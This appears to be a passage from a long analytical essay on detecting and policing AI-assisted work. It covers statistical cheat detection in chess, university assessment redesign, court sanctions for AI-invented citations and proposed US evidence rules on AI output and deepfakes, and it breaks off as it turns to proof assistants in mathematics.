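z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

Suppose Regan analyses 400 moves from 13 games, and the formula gives each move a 50% chance of matching the engine. The expected number of matches is 200, and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10. A player who matches the engine 240 times has a z-score of 4.

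Moves in the same game are not fully independent, so Regan reduces his scores by 10% to 15%. A reduction of 11.5% gives a score of 3.54, which an honest player would reach by luck about one time in 5,000. The full test combines move-matching with two other measures: how often players choose a move as good as the engine's top-ranked move, and how much their other moves weaken their position.

An honest player has a one in 5,000 chance of scoring this high by luck, but how strongly the score suggests cheating depends on the base rate, as it does for a literary prize. If one player in 5,000 cheats in person, there is about one honest player with such a score for every cheat, so the odds that a flagged player cheated are no better than even. If one player in 50 cheats online, the same score gives odds of up to 100 to 1.

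Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above 5.00 in a hall or 4.25 online is enough, without any other evidence, to presume that a player cheated. The player then has to prove otherwise. An honest player would reach 5.00 about once in 3.5 million attempts.

A score of 2.50 can support other evidence of cheating, although about one honest player in 161 would score that high. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) justifies this with the example of a player found carrying a phone. Very few honest players carry one, so hardly any would both carry a phone and happen to play unusually well. An odd detail such as green trainers would add nothing, even if few players wear them, because an accuser can find something odd about almost anyone after deciding to suspect them.

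FIDE puts the odds of cheating at about 1,000 to 1 for a score of 4.25 online, which seems too high. An honest player reaches that score about one time in 90,000. If 1% of players cheat and all of them reach 4.25, the odds that a player with that score cheated are about 900 to 1. If nine in ten cheaters cheat too sparingly to reach it, the odds fall to about 90 to 1.

Regan argues that a less sensitive test leaves the odds unchanged, because it would also miss most honest players who had a brilliant day. This conflicts with his claim that honest players' scores follow the standard bell curve, which would determine how many of them pass the threshold no matter how many cheats the test misses. Odds of 90 to 1 are still strong evidence, but they leave a wrongly accused player with a heavy burden of proof.

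### Why moves reveal more than sentences

A chess engine can rank every possible move, and a player's rating comes mostly from supervised games, so Regan has an independent record of what the player can do. He can also test his error rates on millions of combinations of moves from real games. No engine can rank every possible next sentence of an essay, and authors have no rating that shows how well they write unaided. A school could build a similar record by having each student write a few essays in class, but a student's prose can improve or change with the subject in ways that a rating system doesn't measure.

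Disguising AI help also sacrifices more of its benefit in chess than in essay writing. A player who rejects some of the engine's moves to avoid suspicion is less likely to win. Someone who generates an essay can have a second program reword it to fool detectors, and the essay may be just as good.

Regan also benefits because a new chess engine mostly finds the same best moves as the last one, since the rules of chess haven't changed. A detector trained on older language models, by contrast, can miss text from a new one.

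### Online games

FIDE, the international chess federation, has rules for online tournaments supervised by video, in which players must use a camera, a microphone and a shared screen. Players can be penalised for switching these off even if there is no proof that they cheated. But a camera pointed at a player's face may not show a phone behind the computer.

Online platforms can partly make up for this with data that an arbiter in a hall doesn't have. According to Regan, they record clicks, the time spent on each move and whether the player switched to another window. Unusual behaviour can add to the evidence from the moves. If the two are independent and each gives a z-score of 3.5, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5) / √2, or 4.95, enough to pass FIDE's online threshold.

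Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, including a few belonging to grandmasters, according to Keren's *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). The site has about 200 million members. Oxera's *Computer move?* points out that neither Chess.com nor its rival Lichess has published the details of its detection system. Secrecy makes detection harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many closures are mistakes.

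### When two moves are enough

Regan's test works best against someone who cheats often. Keren measured how much a player could gain by cheating only once or twice in a game. Two copies of the engine Stockfish, both set to play like a club player rated 1500, played each other, and a full-strength copy could occasionally choose a move for White. They played a million games under each condition.

| Help for White | Average score |
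|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, chosen at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 0.585 |
| One move, chosen for the greatest expected gain | 0.705 |
| Two moves, chosen for the greatest expected gain | 0.822 |

One well-timed move helped White more than five random ones. It raised White's results to about those of a player rated 150 points higher, and two moves were equivalent to about 265 points. However, the engines were weak, and the helper could estimate what the player would have done without it. A person in a tournament would have to recognise when to look for help, or have an accomplice who could get a message through.

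The earlier example shows why such help is hard to detect. If the player receives one engine move in each of the 13 games that they would otherwise have missed, the number of matches rises from 200 to 213. The z-score is then 1.3 before Regan's reduction. With two such moves a game it is 2.6, or about 2.3 after the reduction, which is below even the threshold FIDE uses when it has other evidence. The other parts of Regan's test might add a little evidence, since these moves prevent serious mistakes.

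Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose looking at when a player is accurate as well as how often. Honest players tend to make more mistakes as positions get harder, whereas a cheat who gets help at difficult moments may make fewer. Such a cheat could miss enough easy moves to keep the total number of matches normal, leaving Regan's move-matching score unchanged. Turk and Polson's method caught these players in simulated games, with a detection rate that reached 98% for blatant help but was negligible for subtle help. Real players who concentrate hardest in difficult positions might also resemble the simulated cheats.

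Statistics can still help officials decide whom to watch. In 2019, arbiters at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igor Rausis using a phone in a toilet. A FIDE official said the Fair Play Commission had been following him for months because of Regan's analysis. The phone was clearer evidence than the statistics or an ordinary toilet break would have been without it. FIDE banned him for six years.

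### Niemann and Naroditsky

Because a few moves can decide a game, a normal z-score doesn't prove that a player is innocent. In September 2022, 19-year-old Hans Niemann beat Carlsen in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament, and when they met again online two weeks later, he played one move and resigned without explanation (Lipton, 2022). Carlsen later said that Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused in critical positions, according to Nautilus.

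That impression was weak evidence, since people show concentration in different ways. ChessBase (2022) reported that Regan analysed two years of Niemann's games and found his recent performance within the expected range for his rating. Time wrote that Regan was "dismayed" by Carlsen's accusation. Niemann had admitted cheating online when he was younger, and Chess.com concluded in a report that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Regan largely endorsed that report, but neither he nor Chess.com proved that Niemann had cheated in a hall.

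Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and they settled in 2023. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for leaving the tournament without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Neither the settlement nor FIDE's decision established what had happened in the St. Louis game. An honest player's best evidence in such a case is a record of thorough scans before and after the game.

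Players are not very good at spotting cheats. In an experiment by the grandmaster David Smerdon, players could risk tournament points to accuse others of cheating, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. According to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, 69% of the accusations were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

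In 2024 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly accused the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky of cheating in online chess. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Some people on social media inferred that the pressure of the accusations was to blame for his death.

FIDE brought proceedings against Kramnik the following month. In July 2026 its ethics commission banned him from FIDE competitions for two years, with the second year suspended, for his statements about Naroditsky, the Czech grandmaster David Navara and others. According to FIDE, the commission found bullying, psychological abuse and unjustified public accusations, but dismissed several other charges. The commission did not rule on Kramnik's method for identifying cheats because he had not fully disclosed it. It objected to his publicly linking named players with cheating before any institution had adequately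 checked the evidence.

Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also sued FIDE for about $675,000.

FIDE's rules now let players report suspicions privately to an arbiter, but treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than their rating. This protects players who improve quickly. Investigations are confidential until they end, and players who don't trust them may take their suspicions online.

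### Exams at home

Universities moved many exams online during the pandemic and let students take them unsupervised. In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams on behalf of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and on average gave them grades about half a degree class higher than real students' grades.

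The 94% figure reflects what markers noticed during ordinary marking. It does not measure how well they could have detected AI if asked to look for it, or how many real students they would then have wrongly accused. Some of the real students may also have used AI, which would make the grade comparison less clear. But GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the result is unlikely to overstate the problem today.

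Later figures suggest that universities still miss most AI use. In a survey published by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute in February 2025, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier, and 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work. The Guardian found that British universities had confirmed about five cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, or 0.5%. The 18% and 0.5% figures cover different periods, and some students may have had permission, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of about 35 to 1.

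Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* notes that browsers with built-in AI agents, such as Comet, can complete an assignment in a university's online learning system without the student's involvement. The agents can also open the readings and fill in the quizzes, which undermines attempts to verify authorship from activity in that system.

### Telling students the rules, or changing the task

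Universities first responded mostly by telling students what AI use was allowed. A common policy labels each assignment red, amber or green to show how much AI it permits. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Corbin, Dawson and Liu call such changes discursive because they only communicate rules. According to their definition, as quoted by Duke Kunshan University, a discursive change depends on students knowing about the rules, understanding them and complying voluntarily.

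A structural change alters how the task works. If a teacher labels a take-home essay "red", that is a discursive change. Having students write the essay in class, on paper, is a structural change, because it makes the work hard to outsource even for a student who has never read the AI policy. SARUA, an association of southern African universities, highlights Corbin and colleagues' term "enforcement illusion" for what happens when universities rely on guidelines.

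Discursive rules also confuse students who want to obey them. York University (2026) observes that students read the policies in different courses and draw their own conclusions from the inconsistencies. One lecturer may ban the same grammar tool that another recommends. Structural changes reduce this confusion because a student in an exam room can see there is no laptop on the desk.

The distinction isn't absolute, since students can break exam rules too. A student may hide a phone in a sleeve or wear glasses with a tiny display, but an invigilator has a fair chance of noticing. Supervision remains effective as AI gets cleverer, but it has to adapt as devices get smaller. FIDE already forbids smart glasses, watches and pens in the playing hall, and the European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* bar players from bringing their own pens or watches.

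Carrigan (2026) is sympathetic to structural change but worries it will take too long. Universities have little money to redesign thousands of courses, and he thinks trust in their qualifications could collapse before they finish. He therefore wants them to keep improving their guidance in the meantime without letting it crowd out the larger reform. That is sensible as long as they don't describe an essay written under such guidance as proof of what a student can do alone.

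### Secure and open assessment

The University of Sydney has tried to make the larger reform manageable by dividing assessments into two kinds. Secure assessments, which can include written exams, practical tests and interviews, are supervised. In open assessments, such as essays and projects done at home, students may use AI, and teachers can advise on its use but not forbid it. Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, devised this "two-lane approach" with Adam Bridgeman in 2023, and Sydney adopted it across the university in 2025.

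The policy removes rules that staff couldn't enforce. Students who avoid AI in open work may still get lower marks than those who use it, but they no longer compete against rule-breakers. The policy also lets a university supervise a limited number of important assessments and leave the rest for learning.

Averaging marks can undo the benefit of a secure exam. Suppose an exam and an open essay each count for half of a course. A student who gets 90 for an essay that AI mostly wrote and 30 in the exam averages 60, and passes. The certificate would not show how badly the student did in the exam. A university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam separately, but more of them will then fail.

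Several universities have stopped using AI detectors. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's in March 2025. The broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct the previous year, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The University of Cape Town gave up its AI detector later in 2025, and Curtin University in Perth switched off Turnitin's at the start of 2026.

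Dropping a detector protects students from false accusations, including any caused by bias against particular groups, but it doesn't show who wrote an essay. If a university gives up detection and keeps grading the same take-home work, cheating becomes less risky. Sydney's approach at least includes a replacement for detection.

### Pens, interviews and test centres

Handwritten exams are returning in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which students write exam answers, had risen over two academic years by more than 30% at Texas A&M University, nearly 50% at the University of Florida and 80% at the University of California, Berkeley. The increases don't show how many courses changed their exams, but it is hard to think of another explanation for them.

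Oral exams let a teacher ask follow-up questions, which quickly expose someone who has memorised an answer or submitted work they don't understand, but the exams take a lot of time. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, tried to solve this in late 2025 by having an AI voice agent question 36 students about their coursework. The exams lasted about 25 minutes on average, and the software cost about $15 in total. Most of the students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested their understanding, though most also found it more stressful than a written one.

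An AI examiner saves the teacher time, but students still need supervision. A student who takes the exam at home could have a second chatbot listen to the questions and display answers. Recording the student on camera helps, but leaves the exam with the same weakness as online chess. In a monitored room, one member of staff can watch many students at once.

Professional bodies have reached a similar conclusion about exams taken at home. The London-based global Association of Chartered Certified Accountants announced in December 2025 that it would end remote exams from March 2026 except in exceptional circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards. The organisation that runs the LSAT, the main admissions test for American law schools, also moved most candidates back to test centres from August 2026. Both had supervised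 remote exams by camera, which is a weaker form of watching than supervision in person.

### What supervision costs

Chess shows roughly how many staff thorough checks require. FIDE recommends about one fair play specialist for every 50 players at its most important events, and its plan for a 1,000-player tournament has ten specialists and ten local helpers. At 30 seconds each, scanning everyone once would take more than eight hours of work. Ten scanning points could finish in 50 minutes, but few universities could do this for every exam.

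Oral exams take even more staff time. For a course with 300 students, 20-minute interviews with two examiners take 200 hours of staff time, not counting breaks or preparation. Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Using one examiner would halve the interview hours, but a student who disputed the grade could then rely only on a recording, if the university had made one.

Supervised exams can remove arrangements that made coursework manageable for disabled students. Someone who needs frequent rest can spread an essay over two weeks but may struggle in a three-hour exam, even with extra time. Handwriting is a barrier for some people with dyslexia or joint pain, and an interview can be much harder for a student who stammers. European chess organisers face a simple version of this problem, and offer a hand-held detector to players who object for medical reasons to walking through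 a security gate.

Universities can provide separate rooms, scribes and laptops, but these need more staff. Dictation and spelling programs may now include AI, so the university also has to decide how much help to allow. It can do so before the exam and install a version with some features switched off. Candidates who live far from a test centre or care for a relative also lose out when remote exams end, unless the exceptions are generous.

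Some abilities don't fit into an exam. A two-hour exam tests what people can remember and work out under pressure, but a historian may spend months in an archive before finding a good question, and an engineering student may learn most from a design that fails. Many employers also want people who can work well with AI, and an exam that excludes AI can't test that skill.

Supervising parts of a long project is a reasonable compromise. A teacher can watch an experiment, discuss a plan halfway through and question the student about the finished dissertation. A student who had AI write the text may still pass if they understand every step. They would have learned much of what the degree is meant to certify, but perhaps not how to choose a subject or fix a bad first draft.

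## Holding the signer responsible: how courts handle AI

Courts usually hold the person who signed a brief responsible for its faults and leave aside the question of who wrote it. A judge mainly needs the cited cases to be real, the quotations accurate and the argument sound. Courts therefore have little reason to supervise lawyers as they write, and they couldn't keep lawyers in an exam room for the weeks a brief takes.

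### What a signature commits a lawyer to

In American federal civil cases, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, must sign every filing. By presenting it to the court, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports their argument. A judge who finds a breach can fine the signer or make them pay the other side's costs, and the signer's firm normally shares the liability. The penalty should be no heavier than needed to deter the signer and others from repeating the breach.

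Courts first applied this rule prominently to AI in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for the research, and a colleague signed the brief. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

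In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He needed no new rule, because "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they deliberately avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court, not because they used ChatGPT.

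The English High Court took a similar approach in June 2025, when it decided two cases together as Ayinde. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to write the document. The judges reasoned that she had either used AI and untruthfully denied it, or deliberately included false citations, and that either would be contempt of court. They could therefore condemn her conduct without establishing who or what had invented the cases.

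In the other case, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court found this extraordinary, since clients normally rely on their lawyers for the law. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to prosecution for perverting the course of justice. They added that guidance alone had not been enough to stop the misuse of AI.

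Cases have continued to appear since, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed British ones in October 2026. The following month the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

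### Heavier penalties, especially for covering up

The largest American penalty involving a lawyer is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, according to an October analysis of Charlotin's data by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The court issued its orders in December 2025 and March 2026. Someone had deleted the fake cases from the filings but left the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the court called this a coverup.

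Suspension can harm a lawyer more than a fine. In June 2026, in Lnu v. Blanche, the federal appeals court for the western states fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from the case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

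Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they are right on the merits.

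Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest once the problem came up. In Fletcher v. Experian, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". This gives lawyers who have been caught a reason to confess, whereas researchers who declare AI use to a journal often fear that honesty will count against them. Lawyers who notice their own mistake before anyone else have less reason to confess, because they might face no penalty if they stay silent.

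### What the number of cases shows about deterrence

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material AI had invented, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a warning without a penalty.

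American cases rose steeply after Mata. Langham (2026) took these figures from the database in July:

| Year | US cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | | |
| 2024 | 37 | | |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to July | 668 | 58 | 21 |

A rise in Charlotin's count doesn't show that penalties fail to deter lawyers, though one federal judge wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The count also depends on how many people use AI, how often it invents cases, how often somebody notices and how many of the resulting decisions Charlotin finds. If four times as many lawyers used AI and penalties made each of them half as likely to skip checking, the count would still double.

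The table also shows that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the 2025 cases and 9% of the 2026 cases. Some of the 2026 cases may have been awaiting a decision on penalties, and others may have involved people without lawyers, whom judges often treat more leniently. Still, publicity about six-figure penalties may give lawyers an exaggerated idea of what usually happens.

More recently the quarterly count has started to fall. Robert gives worldwide figures of 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and at the same rate the full quarter would reach about 200. The fourth-quarter count will probably rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. His database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those can be from the fourth quarter, so at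 least 33 must be from earlier quarters.

Charlotin largely credits better AI for the decline. That fits poorly with an experiment in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented or got wrong 6.57% of its citations and did significantly worse than some earlier models. But GPT-5.1 is a year old, and people may now be using better models or ones that look cases up.

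If Charlotin is right, neither the rise nor the fall in his count shows whether penalties work. Nor can anyone turn the count into an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since 2023, or one in 42,000. But many lawsuits end without a brief that cites a case, and nobody has checked most of the briefs that cite one. Researchers could estimate the rate much better by checking the citations in a random sample of filings every year, and they wouldn't need to know which lawyers had used AI.

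### Certificates of AI use

Some judges wanted more than a lawyer's signature. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges issued their own standing orders, which apply to every case before them, and some required lawyers to disclose any use of AI.

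A certificate can remind a hurried lawyer to check citations. It also makes a false statement easier to punish, since the lawyer cannot claim to have misunderstood a general duty. But Rule 11 already requires lawyers to check, and one who signs a brief without reading the cases may sign the certificate just as readily. Honest lawyers may not know whether their software uses AI, like the researchers who have to declare AI use to journals. Disclosure doesn't help the judge much, because the clerk still has to look up the citations.

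The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate for all its lawyers in 2023. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, and in 2024 the court dropped the idea and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for what they filed. The same court fined the lawyer in Fletcher in 2026, so it evidently didn't need the certificate to punish her. Clio, which sells software to law firms, likewise argues against AI-specific conduct rules on the grounds that lawyers have always had to supervise the people and tools that work in their name.

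Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases kept appearing despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training. The orders may still have prevented others.

Florida's wording is better. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida courts now require filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This rule covers the filing itself, so a clerk can enforce it without asking about AI. Certificates may also make sense for people who have already broken the rules. In Lnu v. Blanche, the court required certifications from the sanctioned firm for two years.

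### When the judge makes the mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and described new procedures to prevent a repeat.

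A lawyer can also pass the error on to a judge. In Shahid v. Esaam, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. The order relied on two cases that did not exist. An appeals court threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not fine the judge.

The parties found these mistakes quickly, and everyone knew who had signed the rulings. But judges are much harder to punish than lawyers, because federal judges hold office for life and litigants cannot sue them for a bad decision. Few lawyers would want to give up these protections, which shield judges from pressure by powerful people who dislike a ruling, but they mean that a court has to rely more on its own checking. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on a panel of three judges and concludes that practical safeguards in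 judges' offices work better than blanket bans on AI.

### Three conditions for responsibility to work

Holding the signer responsible can replace a rule about AI if someone can find a fault in the work, trace it to a person and punish that person enough to matter. The signer then has a reason to check the work, whether it came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or the signer's own memory.

Invented citations satisfy all three conditions when a lawyer signs the brief. Opposing lawyers can look up every case and have a strong motive to expose a false one. The signature identifies who is responsible for the brief, so the court can fine that person and a regulator can take away their licence. A lawyer wrongly accused of inventing an obscure case can easily disprove the charge by producing a copy, while a novelist accused because of a detector score has no such proof.

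Punishment may become less effective as AI improves, because fewer errors make it less risky for lawyers to skip checking. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and checking them takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being wrong, there is a 74% chance that at least one is. Suppose also that a court would notice half the time, and that getting caught would cost the lawyer $3,000. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of 0.74 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $1,110. That is more than the $600 cost of checking, so a lawyer who cares only about money will check.

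If better AI reduces the chance of an error to 5% per brief, the expected cost of skipping the check falls to $75. The same lawyer stops checking, and more false citations reach the court. The cost of getting caught would have to rise to $24,000 to restore the incentive to check. Making the check cheaper would also work, without ruining anyone over a single lapse.

Software can already do much of this checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs, mostly written before lawyers used AI, and had GPT-5 look for the errors with access to legal databases and the web.

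| Error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The 84% is more worrying, because a misdescribed real case can mislead a judge who only checks that it exists. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

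Faults are even harder to find in an argument that is plausible but poor. Suppose a chatbot drafts a contract claim that cites only real cases and describes them correctly, but misses the one argument that would have won. The opposing lawyers would have pointed out an invented case, but they have no reason to point out this omission. The judge may think the client had a weak claim. The client could sue for malpractice, but would first have to discover the omission and then usually prove that the better argument would have succeeded. Rule 11 gives little help because it requires an argument to have a basis in law but doesn't require it to be the best one available.

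Punishment works poorly on people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, or 59%. They have no licence to lose, and many have little money. Some can't easily check a citation, because the full text of many decisions is available only through expensive databases. A court can dismiss their claim, but that may deprive someone with a good case of the only hearing they will get. Liu and colleagues propose giving them free access to the law and telling them plainly that AI invents cases, which seems a better use of effort than fining them.

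### Evidence needs more than a signature

A judge can check a brief against the published law, but the court may have nothing comparable for checking evidence about a past event. A video is useful in court because a camera recorded an event, so a fake proves nothing, however realistic it looks. A lawyer could also submit a fake in good faith, having received it from a client.

The committee of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts has spent three years on two versions of this problem. In one, both sides know that AI produced the evidence but disagree about whether it is reliable. In the other, someone presents an AI fake as a genuine recording.

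The committee addressed the reliability of acknowledged AI output in proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Under the existing Rule 702, before a jury hears a human expert, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony would help, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. But a party might avoid this test by submitting a program's conclusion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition results, which might come from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 707 would have applied the same four requirements to the program's output.

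### Objections to Rule 707

The committee published the draft for comment in August 2025, after an 8–1 vote in which only the Department of Justice dissented. It had received more than 70 comments when the comment period closed in February 2026.

Many people thought the draft covered too much, because it applied to "machine-generated" evidence and exempted only simple instruments such as thermometers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice feared that location data and ordinary surveillance footage would face a stricter test. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts needed to defend or challenge a complicated system.

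The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the committee was addressing a speculative problem. The American Bar Association also called the proposed rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness, whose testimony is in a hearing packet published by U.S. Courts (2026), searched for attempts to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, particularly in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because the witness's search covered only generative AI, which excludes facial recognition, and a case that ends in a guilty plea may leave no ruling to find.

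Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable evidence. The rule would set out how to get AI output admitted without an expert, which might make doing so look normal. The American College of Trial Lawyers nonetheless endorsed the proposal, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should have to meet the same standard.

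### The committee postpones a decision

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 and rewrote it instead. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". A party would have to give the other side notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, which might include independent tests of the system's accuracy.

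The expert requirement addresses the worry about encouraging unreliable evidence and gives the other side someone to question under oath, but it also makes the problem of cost worse. The definition of AI remains very broad, covering any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives people have set. A lawyer could argue that this includes a thermostat, though Rule 707 would apply only where the output resembled expert testimony.

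The committee that oversees all the federal rules left the draft for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the rule makers were also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges.

Rulemakers scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether rules on AI evidence were needed at all. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged participants to ask whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disputes over the burden on litigants, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and reports that officials are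 "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The deepfake draft

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that one side says is an AI fake. Under the current Rule 901, someone who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice can be enough, which made more sense when few people could imitate a voice convincingly.

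Suppose a woman offers a threatening voicemail in court and her former husband says that AI made it. Under the draft, he would first have to produce evidence beyond his own word from which a jury could reasonably find that the voicemail was fake, such as phone records showing no call. If he did, she would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than the one she faces now, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. She might do this with her phone company's records or the original file.

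Requiring the person who challenges a recording to present evidence first prevents people from disputing every inconvenient recording and making their opponents pay to defend it. But it could also leave the victim of a convincing fake without a remedy. If the voice sounds right and detection tools give conflicting results, he needs evidence from outside the recording, and he may have none if the supposed call took place while he was alone at home.

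The committee has prepared this draft but not approved it. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee kept the text in reserve in 2025 so that it could act quickly if deepfakes became a problem. That November its reporter, the scholar who prepares its drafts, knew of no reported case about a deepfake offered as evidence. But two months earlier, a California trial judge had dismissed a lawsuit, Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The judge had noticed the witness's flat voice and looping expressions, which a better generator would not have produced.

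## Checking the result instead of its maker: mathematics and software

A judge can look up whether a cited case exists, but no database shows whether the rest of a brief is well argued. In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument and reject it if one fails. This is the strongest form of product rule. If a check covers everything readers rely on, they can accept the work without knowing whether a professor, a student or a chatbot wrote it.

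Mathematicians wanted such a check before AI could write proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

### How a proof assistant works

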